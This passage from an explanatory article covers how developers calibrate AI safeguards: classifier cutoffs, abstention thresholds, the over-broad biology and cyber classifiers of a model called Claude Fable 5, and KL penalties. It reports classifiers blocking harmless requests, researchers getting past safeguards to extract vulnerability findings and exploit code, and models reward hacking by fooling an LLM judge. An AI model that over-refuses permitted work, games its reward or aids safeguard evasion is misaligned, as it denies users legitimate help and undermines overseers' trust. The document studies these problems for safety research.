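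Such information matters most where harmful and harmless requests look alike. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested activation probes on harmful requests and harmless requests about the same topics. With cutoffs carried over from other data, the main probes blocked most of the harmless requests, and even the better reference versions blocked 9 to 18 of 70. The paper suggests also using authenticated evidence of a user's role and authorisation, so that a high probe score alone can't override that evidence.

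*BioTIER* (2026) sets out such a policy for biology. One tier of content would be open to everyone, another only to verified scientists with institutional oversight, and a third to almost nobody. Some content about especially dangerous pathogens would stay restricted even for verified scientists. The main obstacles are that people can share or fake credentials, institutions differ in how well they supervise their staff, and verifying someone's identity doesn't show that they mean well.

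Developers may also need separate cutoffs where a classifier's scores are less accurate, such as in languages with little training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examines harmful prompts in such languages that models answered despite a classifier that triggers a steering vector towards refusal when it flags a prompt. Recalibrating the cutoff would fix most of these failures in Gemma but not in Qwen, which usually answered even when the classifier had flagged the prompt and triggered the steering.

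### Declining to answer when unsure

Developers face a similar choice when the danger is a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and declining scores 0. A model with probability p of being correct should answer only if p > L / (1 + L). If L is 3, the threshold is 75%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating this rule in the prompt. The researchers tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with short factual questions. All four models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, each scored worse than a model that never answered, so they were still too confident.

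With smaller models, a prompt's wording may affect how often they decline to answer, while the threshold it states has little or no effect. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points.

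Applying the threshold outside the model gives more control. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used labelled examples to convert the response into a probability, and showed the answer only if that probability passed the threshold. The system answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But the conversion did not always carry over to new questions. When Moon calibrated it on one trivia dataset and applied it to another at a 75% threshold, the system did worse than if it had never answered.

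A better estimate of correctness can reduce errors without making the system decline more often. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate selector to judge Qwen3-14B's answers. With a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence, the model answered 20.2% of TriviaQA questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. With the selector, it answered 30.9%, and 14.5% were wrong. On NQ-Open, the selector also beat the filter but scored below a system that always declined.

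## What did it cost to block almost all biology questions in Claude Fable 5?

The weapons classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of queries. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader classifiers, which flagged nearly every biology question and sent it to an older model. Anthropic retrained the classifiers in August, and these biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

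The biology block mostly hurt people who asked about biology. In the model's first 40 or so days of service, before the August change, they mostly got the older model's answers. How much the block hurt them depends on the alternative. Anthropic says that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and a delay would also have left biologists with the older model.

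### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on 9 June, are the same underlying model. A small group of vetted partners got Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, and everyone else got Fable 5. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (using Claude's output to train a competing model). In Anthropic's own apps, requests flagged for biology or cybersecurity went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice about the switch.

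Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic doubted that this was still enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, even though Anthropic had not trained its models for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

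Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats the model as able to give people with basic technical training significant help in making known chemical or biological weapons. It judges that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, but calls this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. Six teams used the model to plan a crop's defence against an engineered fungus, three with plant disease specialists and three with general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans, made in 16 hours, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge.

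The purpose of a biology request is also hard to judge from the request itself. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A person planning an attack can present their work as such research.

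Anthropic therefore used a wide "safety margin", deliberately setting the classifiers to block requests it knew were probably harmless. In signal detection terms, a wider margin is a stricter cutoff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch.

The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, many of which unlock only one behaviour. If the blocked region extends well beyond the dangerous requests, an attacker who gets slightly past its edge reaches only material unlikely to do harm. Visible safeguards need this protection because attackers can probe them and see what gets blocked, as Anthropic explained in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026).

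### Who lost access

The classifiers flagged requests unrelated to laboratory work. A journalist asked Fable 5 how misinformation about cancer spreads online and got a reply from Opus 4.8 instead, according to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026). A notice said the safeguards flagged messages on "most cybersecurity or biology topics" and might also flag safe, normal content.

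Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute of the Gates Foundation, reported that inputs such as "Hello" were blocked, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. The classifiers may have reacted to something other than the greeting, because they check all of the model's input, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A disease modeller's stored notes could therefore trigger a block before they ask anything.

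Even supporters of the release thought the classifiers were too strict. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions covers fallbacks for any reason, including cybersecurity and distillation as well as biology, and counts both correct and mistaken blocks. Two much smaller figures are easy to confuse with it. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic covered only a safeguard against frontier AI development. At first, that safeguard weakened answers without notifying the user. The 0.05% figure from Cunningham and colleagues covered only the narrower weapons classifiers.

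As with the 2025 classifiers and chemistry, an overall average is a poor measure of the burden on the people most affected, and Anthropic did not publish the share of biology sessions with a fallback.

Blocking lowered Fable 5's scores much more on some tests than on others. Vals AI scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the overall score was 75.14% with Opus 4.8's answers and 74.92% with blocks counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved the model from second place to 94th.

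### More blocked coding requests in July

On 12 June Anthropic suspended both models after the US government imposed export controls on them. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so these false positives are hard to weigh against the benefit.

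Closing the gap probably had little direct benefit. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. An attacker who lost access to this behaviour in Fable 5 could get it from another model. But closing the gap did help resolve the dispute that had taken the model offline.

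After the relaunch, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
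| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin catches some |

Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A better classifier can't supply that information, but it can reduce false refusals in the bottom two rows, where the content is usually a good guide to whether a request is harmful.

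### The August revision

Anthropic changed the biology classifier on 6 August. It first rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then made new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

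Everyday health questions, such as requests to interpret lab results or explain symptoms, now usually reach Fable 5, and so do questions from people learning biology. Healthcare professionals can also get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still lead to fallbacks, so Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

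The 85% reduction gives a rough idea of how many blocks at launch were mistaken. If the mix of requests stayed the same and the new classifier rarely blocks anything the old one allowed, about 85 of every 100 earlier biology fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. The other 15 include legitimate research too, so probably more than 85% of the original fallbacks were for harmless requests.

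Those mistakes have to be weighed against the benefit of an earlier release, which gave users in every other field about 40 more days with the new model. A stronger criticism is that Anthropic could have written the detailed exceptions before June. Anthropic says the rewriting and retraining took "several weeks". It was foreseeable that users would ask about lab results. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch, but it doesn't say what a similar effort on biology would have achieved.

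### Better discrimination or a looser cutoff?

Anthropic's account suggests that fallbacks fell partly because the classifier became better at recognising danger and partly because the company accepted more risk. It says the classifier is better at telling benign from dual-use requests, and its diagram shows the boundary moving to let more requests through.

The difference matters a great deal for safety. Suppose the launch classifier diverted 95% of harmless biology requests and 99.9% of harmful ones, and the revision cut the first figure by 85%. The next table uses these invented rates and the bell-curve model to compare two ways of making that cut.

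| Classifier | Harmless requests diverted | Harmful requests diverted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 95% | 99.9% | 1.4 |
| Same classifier, looser cutoff | 14% | 65% | 1.4 |
| Better classifier | 14% | 99% | 3.4 |

Both changes would let Anthropic report 85% fewer false positives, but with the looser cutoff, about a third of the harmful requests would reach the stronger model.

A looser cutoff alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. Anthropic changed the rules and the training data, and the newly allowed requests are recognisably different from research on viruses or toxins. A classifier that has learned this difference uses information that a block on nearly all biology doesn't use. But part of the improvement came from replacing one very broad blocked subject with several narrower ones. A toxicologist with a harmless question is still likely to get the weaker model, so the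 classifier may have become only slightly better at telling harmless toxicology questions from dangerous ones.

Anthropic has not published the share of harmful requests that either version misses, and "generally trigger" could describe a wide range of rates. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would need to run the old and new classifiers on the same labelled requests, including harmful ones disguised as ordinary research. It could then adjust the old classifier's cutoff until both diverted the same share of harmless requests, and compare how many harmful ones each caught. Repeating this within virology and toxicology would show whether researchers in those fields had benefited. Anthropic would also have to test how much effort a jailbreak takes, because a narrower margin could make jailbreaks easier.

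### How much does a fallback save?

The gap between the two Vals AI scores on GPQA Diamond means that about 38% of all the questions were blocked by Fable 5's classifiers and then answered correctly by Opus 4.8. For questions of this kind, falling back to Opus 4.8 recovered most of the correct answers that refusals would have lost.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 recovers less on work that needs the stronger model. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, which could explain part of the gap. In a separate blind comparison, Anthropic's scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos-class models to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Professional biologists therefore lose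 the most from a fallback, and their requests still trigger it most often.

The rule for choosing between answering and refusing can be extended to include a fallback. As before, p is the probability that a request is harmful, and L_b and L_h are the losses from refusing a harmless request and fully answering a harmful one. Let k be the loss from a fallback on a harmless request, as a share of L_b, and let s be the share of L_h that remains when the weaker model answers a harmful request. A fallback is better than a full answer when

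p / (1 − p) > kL_b / [(1 − s)L_h]

and a refusal is better than a fallback when

p / (1 − p) > (1 − k)L_b / (sL_h).

Suppose that L_h is 1,000 times L_b, that falling back to the weaker model is a tenth as bad as a refusal for a harmless user, and that the weaker model gives an attacker 1% as much dangerous help. The system should then give a full answer when p is below about 0.01%, use the fallback up to about 8%, and refuse above that. Without a fallback, it should refuse whenever p is above about 0.1%.

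The fallback thus spares harmless users between 0.1% and 8% from a refusal. But because a false positive now does less harm to the user, it also justifies giving a weaker answer to those between 0.01% and 0.1%, who would otherwise have received a full one. The benefit depends on how safe the weaker model is. If it gave an attacker 10% as much help as the full model, the system should start refusing at about 0.9% instead of 8%.

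When the classifier blocks a question, developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that developers have to include the fallback setting in every call because no account-wide switch exists. If a retry button or secondary agent sends a call without it, a blocked question will still return a refusal.

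One flagged message can also affect the rest of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the app stays on the Opus model after a fallback until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback if the flagged request is still in the conversation.

Blocked biology requests have become more expensive since launch. In June, Anthropic did not charge for input when a classifier blocked a request before the model produced any output. It now charges for these blocks in biology, but not in cybersecurity, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards harder. Anthropic says biology has one of the lowest false-positive rates among its categories, but a researcher whose harmless question is blocked still pays for both the blocked request and the answer from Opus.

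### Checking the user instead of the request

Anthropic now offers the Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers whose legitimate questions look dangerous. Verified organisations can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for internal research and development, with safeguards that allow more biology. These looser safeguards are justified as long as Anthropic checks applicants well enough to keep harmful requests rare among them.

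Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* invites applications from organisations that do legitimate life sciences research, so a student or independent researcher outside one may be unable to apply. Anthropic also says it is factoring "account trust signals" into its safeguards for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. These could help people who can't apply, but Anthropic doesn't describe them, and a harmless new user may have little account history.

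The August rules remain largely in place for Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic still advises against using the Fable models for professional biology research, and a large fraction of dual-use requests still go to a weaker model. That model is now Opus 5, which is better at biology than Opus 4.8, so users lose less from a fallback than they did in June.

Opus 5.5, which is more capable in biology than its predecessor, Opus 5, now has classifiers similar to Fable 5's. They send dual-use questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Opus 5 answers biology questions without falling back to another model because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 of the long research tasks that could create serious risk.

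## Does every training sample need a KL penalty?

The classifiers around Fable 5 restrain a finished model. Developers can also restrain a model during training with a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model. The standard penalty has the same strength, β, for every sample. It measures how far the model has moved, whether or not the move does harm. Other methods instead limit the average harm of a model's replies.

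Not every sample needs the penalty. In image-generation experiments, a method that penalised only about a tenth of the samples learned nearly as fast as training with no penalty and avoided most of the damage to image quality. It is less clear which samples do need it. Two methods that adjust β while training on pairs of replies both beat a fixed β, but they raise it for opposite kinds of pairs.

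### Reward models and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score is called the reward. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but no program can check whether advice is helpful, so developers train a reward model to predict which of two replies people would prefer. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer reply a to reply b is

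P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)])).

A reward difference of 1 therefore means that the reward model expects people to choose the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time.

Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to get high rewards without doing what its developers wanted. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on school maths with another language model as the judge. Without any restraint, one model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. The researchers saw replies full of extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which fooled the judge.

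The damage often appears only after a period of real improvement. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. As the model moved further from its starting point, the reward model's scores kept rising, while those of a stronger "gold" reward model rose and then fell. The main reason for penalising distance from the starting point is that a reward model is most reliable on replies like those it was trained on.

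### What β controls

With a KL penalty, training looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward for replies y to prompts x. The second is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the model's own replies, multiplied by β. A reply that is ten times as likely as it was under the reference model π_ref has a log ratio of log 10, or about 2.3. At β = 0.5, its penalty is 1.15 points of reward.

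The best possible model under this objective is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Each reply's new probability is its original probability times a factor that grows with its reward. If two replies start out equally likely and their rewards differ by Δr, the higher-reward one ends up exp(Δr / β) times as likely as the other. For Δr = 1, that is about 2.7 times at β = 1 and 7.4 times at β = 0.5.

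The formula gives the same result whether the reward difference is real or spurious. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give each of three replies: a mediocre one with a reward of 0, a better one with a reward of 1, and a bad one that the reward model mistakenly scores 1 as well.

| β | Mediocre reply | Better reply | Bad reply that fools the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 33% | 33% | 33% |
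| 1 | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| Near 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Raising the KL coefficient β suppresses the shifts toward both the bad reply and the better one, and lowering it allows both, so no value of β favours the better one. Moving a refusal threshold similarly affects harmful and harmless requests together. To treat the two replies differently, training needs some evidence about which rewards to trust.

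### Penalising only suspicious samples

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gets that evidence from additional reward models. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, on two tasks. One reward measured how accurately an image displayed the requested words. The other, GenEval, measured whether it showed the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Neither reward measured whether the image looked good.

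GARDO works as follows:

1. The model makes 24 images for each prompt, and the training reward scores them.
2. Two other reward models, Aesthetic and ImageReward, score the same images. Training does not try to raise these scores.
3. The software works out what share of the batch each image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share it beats on the other two. An image that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% and 30% on the others gets 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70.
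4. The KL penalty applies only to the images with the highest results, initially the top 10%. This share can rise or fall during training, but it stayed at around 10%.
5. The current model replaces the reference model whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 training steps if it doesn't.
6. Among images with above-average rewards, training gives more weight to those that look least like the others made for the same prompt.

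The value from step 3, which He and colleagues call uncertainty, detects disagreement only when the training reward overrates an image. An image that the training reward underrates gets a low value and no penalty, which makes sense because a model can't exploit a reward that is too low.

The next table shows the results after 600 steps on the text task and 2,000 on GenEval. HPSv3 is a reward model for image quality that was not used in training or in choosing which images to penalise.

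| Training method | Text accuracy | HPSv3 after text training | GenEval score | HPSv3 after GenEval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| Uniform penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity step | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

On the text task, GARDO nearly matched the accuracy of unpenalised training and kept image quality at its original level. On GenEval, it matched the unpenalised score but lost some image quality, and the uniform penalty produced better-looking images. A developer who cared more about appearance than about following the prompt could reasonably prefer the uniform penalty there.

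A uniform KL penalty lowers scores partly because it slows training. With a different training algorithm and β = 0.04, a uniformly penalised model scored 0.72 on GenEval after 400 steps and 0.90 after 1,200. GARDO scored 0.95 after 400 steps.

A uniform penalty can also make it harder for a model to learn abilities that the reference model lacks. He et al. trained models to draw one to nine objects, then asked them to draw ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. Training raised this to 9% with a uniform penalty (β = 0.04), 28% with no penalty and 38% with GARDO.

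### Which part of GARDO does the work?

GARDO changes several things at once. Compared with training without a penalty, the full method raised HPSv3 by 1.64 on the text task and 2.54 on GenEval. The version without the diversity step achieved 68% and 74% of those gains, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on that step. A change in how the algorithm scales rewards may account for a little of it, since that change alone raised HPSv3 by about 0.2.

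The remaining gain comes from penalising selected images and resetting the reference model, but He and colleagues report no experiment that separates the two. Ackermann and colleagues' work on text suggests that resets can matter a lot. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a stronger reward model as the final judge. Resetting the reference model raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β did as well. On a broader set of instructions, however, resets made little difference to two models and lowered a third model's win rate from 52.8% to 49.2%.

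GARDO also used a weaker penalty on average. It applied β = 0.04 to about a tenth of the images, which averages 0.004 per image, compared with 0.01 for the uniform penalty. Some of its speed may come from this weaker average penalty. A run with a uniform β of 0.004 and the same resets would show how much choosing which images to penalize adds, but the published tables don't include one.

Resets also loosen the restraint over time. If training reaches its optimum before each reset, each stage multiplies a reply's probability by another factor of exp(r / β). After i stages the total factor is exp(i·r / β), the same as a single stage with β divided by i. Ackermann and colleagues derive this result, but found that resets work better in practice than simply lowering β. GARDO's text model lost some quality with longer training. Between 600 and 1,400 steps, its text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96,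 but its HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and its GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.60.

### A different β for each batch or pair

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for π* to express the reward in terms of the model, as β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that is the same for both replies. Training then raises the preferred reply's reward relative to the rejected one's. A lower β lets the model move further from the reference model.

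Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *β-DPO* that the best β depends on how much the two replies in a pair differ in quality. When the replies were similar, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a small model's win rate from 42% to 33%. When the rejected reply was much worse, a higher β tended to help. They argue that the model learns little from such easy pairs and can overfit to them.

Their method sets β for each batch of pairs:

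β_batch = [1 + α(M − M₀)] · β₀.

Here M is the average reward gap in the batch, M₀ is a running average of earlier gaps, β₀ is the starting value (usually 0.1), and α sets how strongly β responds. Batches with unusually large gaps get a higher β. The method also drops a fifth of the pairs, mostly those with unusual gaps. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate was 51.5% with ordinary DPO, 55.2% with the changing β, and 57.1% when pairs were also dropped.

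Using the same formula to set β for each pair did worse than using it for each batch. When 40% of the pairs had a large gap in quality, the win rate was 29.2% with a fixed β, 34.9% with one β per batch and 16.8% with one per pair. Mislabelled and other unusual pairs received extreme values of β, whereas averaging over a batch reduced their influence.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which avoids this failure while still setting β per pair. The method estimates how strongly the model would favour the preferred reply if β were slightly higher or lower. It does this without training more models, by mixing the outputs of the current model and the reference model. It then moves β for that pair in whichever direction would separate the replies better, or leaves it unchanged if neither would. Each adjustment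 is small, so one strange pair can't get an extreme value.

With Llama-3-8B, ε-DPO won 46.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for reply length, compared with 43.4% for β-DPO and 40.3% for ordinary DPO. On MT-Bench, another test of chat quality, ε-DPO and ordinary DPO both scored 8.0.

The two methods raise β for different pairs. β-DPO raises it for pairs with a large reward gap, while Lee, Han and colleagues found that their method tends to raise it for pairs with a small gap, where the model's preference between the replies is unclear. Both can work partly because β has two effects in DPO. It limits how far the model moves from the reference model and scales how strongly each pair changes the model. At the start of training, doubling β for a pair doubles that pair's influence. Raising β therefore does more than add caution, and these results don't show which pairs need more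 restraint. The benchmarks measured the quality of replies, not safety.

### Protecting fifty tokens

The penalty can also vary by token. Companies often fine-tune a safe model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can make the model stop refusing harmful requests. A KL penalty on every token can preserve refusals, but it may limit how well the model learns the new task.

To find the tokens that matter most to refusals, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, gave harmful questions to a safety-trained Qwen model and to the version without that training. They then picked the 50 tokens whose probability the training increased most, which include "I", "cannot" and "provide", but also a comma. Making these tokens more likely at every step cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking them raised it to 41.5%. The same changes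 to random tokens made almost no difference.

The PACT method penalises changes only in the probabilities of these tokens relative to one another, with more weight on the most important ones. When a training example contains a harmful question and a harmful answer, reading both weakens the safe reference model's tendency to refuse. PACT therefore also changes the target by mixing in the reference model's predictions from the answer alone, mainly near the start of the answer.

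The next table shows the effect of adding each part in turn. Wang, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model to sort news articles by topic, with harmful examples making up 10% of the training data. The last column gives the share of harmful requests in HarmBench that succeeded.

| Penalty | Accuracy on news articles | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 89.3% | 73.0% |
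| Only the 50 safety tokens | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| More weight on the most important tokens | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| Reference predictions without the question | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| Less use of those predictions later in the reply | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Restricting the penalty to 50 tokens contributed only 4 points of the improvement and didn't raise task accuracy. The new target contributed 41 points. In this experiment, the penalty's target mattered much more than the number of tokens the penalty covered.

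The effect of a fixed-weight penalty can also vary widely between examples. PACT's penalty stayed small on ordinary training examples and became much larger on harmful ones, although nobody had labelled them. Harmful examples pushed the model away from its safe behaviour, so the same weight produced more resistance.

### Is distance the right thing to penalise?

A model can move far from its reference model because it has improved, so several groups have looked for a more direct way to stop reward hacking.

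Ackermann and colleagues penalise sharp peaks in the reward instead of distance from the reference model. They reason that a hack often depends on a narrow trick, such as a format that confuses the judge, so a small change to the reply would lose the reward. A good reply should keep most of its reward when reworded. Their method, gradient regularisation, penalises the squared length of the gradient of the average reward with respect to the model's parameters. This steers training towards flatter regions, where they argue the reward is more accurate.

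They compared it with a KL penalty on school maths, using either a fixed rule or a language model as the judge. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

| Model and source of reward | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, fixed rule | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, fixed rule | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, language model | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
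| 1.5 billion parameters, language model | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty prevented a collapse when the larger model could exploit its judge, but lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points when the reward came from a reliable rule. The penalty's value therefore depends on how easy the reward is to exploit. Gradient regularisation did best in all four cases, but it also uses a single strength for all samples, so its success is not evidence for varying the penalty by sample. It could also fail if a reward model makes the same mistake over a wide range of replies. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers of every kind, there might be no sharp peak for gradient regularisation to avoid.

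Pessimism, by contrast, does treat samples differently, by lowering the reward wherever it is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule for how much to subtract. If the possible rewards for a reply follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, training should use

μ − σ² / (2β).

Suppose several reward models score two replies, and each reply has a mean reward of 2. The first reply's scores are identical (σ = 0), while the second's vary (σ = 1). At β = 0.5, the second reply's reward falls to 1. If the replies started out equally likely, the first ends up 7.4 times as likely as the second, while an ordinary KL penalty would leave them equally likely.

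The rule needs accurate estimates of uncertainty, but developers rarely have many reward models to compare. With five, the typical error in the estimate of σ² is about 71%. Hahami and colleagues' argument is mathematical, so how well the rule works in training still needs to be tested.

Too much pessimism can also be worse than none. Wang, Liu and Blanchet measured the highest score each method reached on a separate gold reward model. Training for the worst plausible reward peaked at 0.79, while two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, reached 1.20 and 1.27. Their own method reached 1.43 without a KL penalty in its objective.

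That method minimises regret, the gap in reward between the chosen policy and the best one under the same plausible rewards. Suppose two replies have estimated rewards of 1 and 0, and the total error in those estimates could be up to 2. Maximising the worst-case reward means choosing each reply half the time, which ignores the evidence that the first is better. Minimising the worst-case regret instead means choosing the first reply 75% of the time.

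Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show that a stronger KL penalty can preserve errors that training would have removed. They trained a tiny model on single-digit multiplication using a flawed checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each question. Both get the same reward, so at the KL optimum wrong answers make up the same share of accepted answers as in the reference model, whatever the penalty strength β.

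Actual training did better than that optimum when each question had its own accepted wrong answer. That answer was rejected on every other question, and because the model uses the same parameters for all questions, training made it less likely everywhere. Raising β to 0.3 pulled the model back towards its old mistakes and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. However, when the same wrong answer was accepted on all questions, some training runs made it much more common, so staying close to the reference model would be safer with that flaw. The model had only about 100,000 parameters, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown.

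### The case for a uniform β

A uniform penalty applies whether or not anyone recognises a hack. Methods such as GARDO and pessimism miss errors that all their reward models share. If every reward model overrates confident answers, they will all give similarly high scores to a confident but false answer. GARDO will then apply no penalty, and a pessimistic rule will subtract nothing. Hahami and colleagues note earlier findings that groups of reward models can fail in the same way. Training may make this worse, because a model penalised only on flagged samples can increase its reward through hacks that the other reward models miss.

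The uniform penalty also protects abilities that the reward doesn't measure. When He and colleagues trained their image model on text accuracy without a penalty, its GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52. With a uniform β of 0.01, the score was 0.64. GARDO preserved this ability too, but its two additional reward models had to suit the task, and a developer might not know in advance which abilities are at risk.

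A small penalty may be enough to prevent most reward hacking. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested a related KL penalty at strengths from 0.01 to 1. Without the penalty, models hacked the reward in 41.8% to 54.7% of cases. Even the smallest strength nearly eliminated hacking, except under a prompt labelled "Pro-hack", where 7.6% remained. Larger values mainly reduced accuracy. If that holds for other tasks, much of the harm from a uniform β comes from setting it too high.

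Developers can also combine the two approaches. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes a method for training image models with two penalties, one for moving away from a recent version of the model and one for moving away from the original. The first has a fixed coefficient, while the second varies with each image's reward, because a large fixed penalty slowed learning. A similar design could apply a small KL penalty to every sample and a stronger one where reward models disagree, so that training would still somewhat discourage a hack that all the reward models missed.

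## Can training teach a model how careful to be with each request?

A KL penalty restrains a model whether or not its replies are harmful. Developers can also train against harm directly, by scoring each reply for harmfulness and rewarding low scores.

The selectivity of the model's caution depends on how training uses those scores. An early method limited the average harm across all prompts, so very safe replies could offset unsafe ones. Later methods penalise each unsafe reply, or teach the model to reason about the request and help as far as its rules allow. In most of the experiments below, these later methods reduced harmful replies without making the model less helpful. Fewer experiments measured false refusals.

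### A limit on average harm

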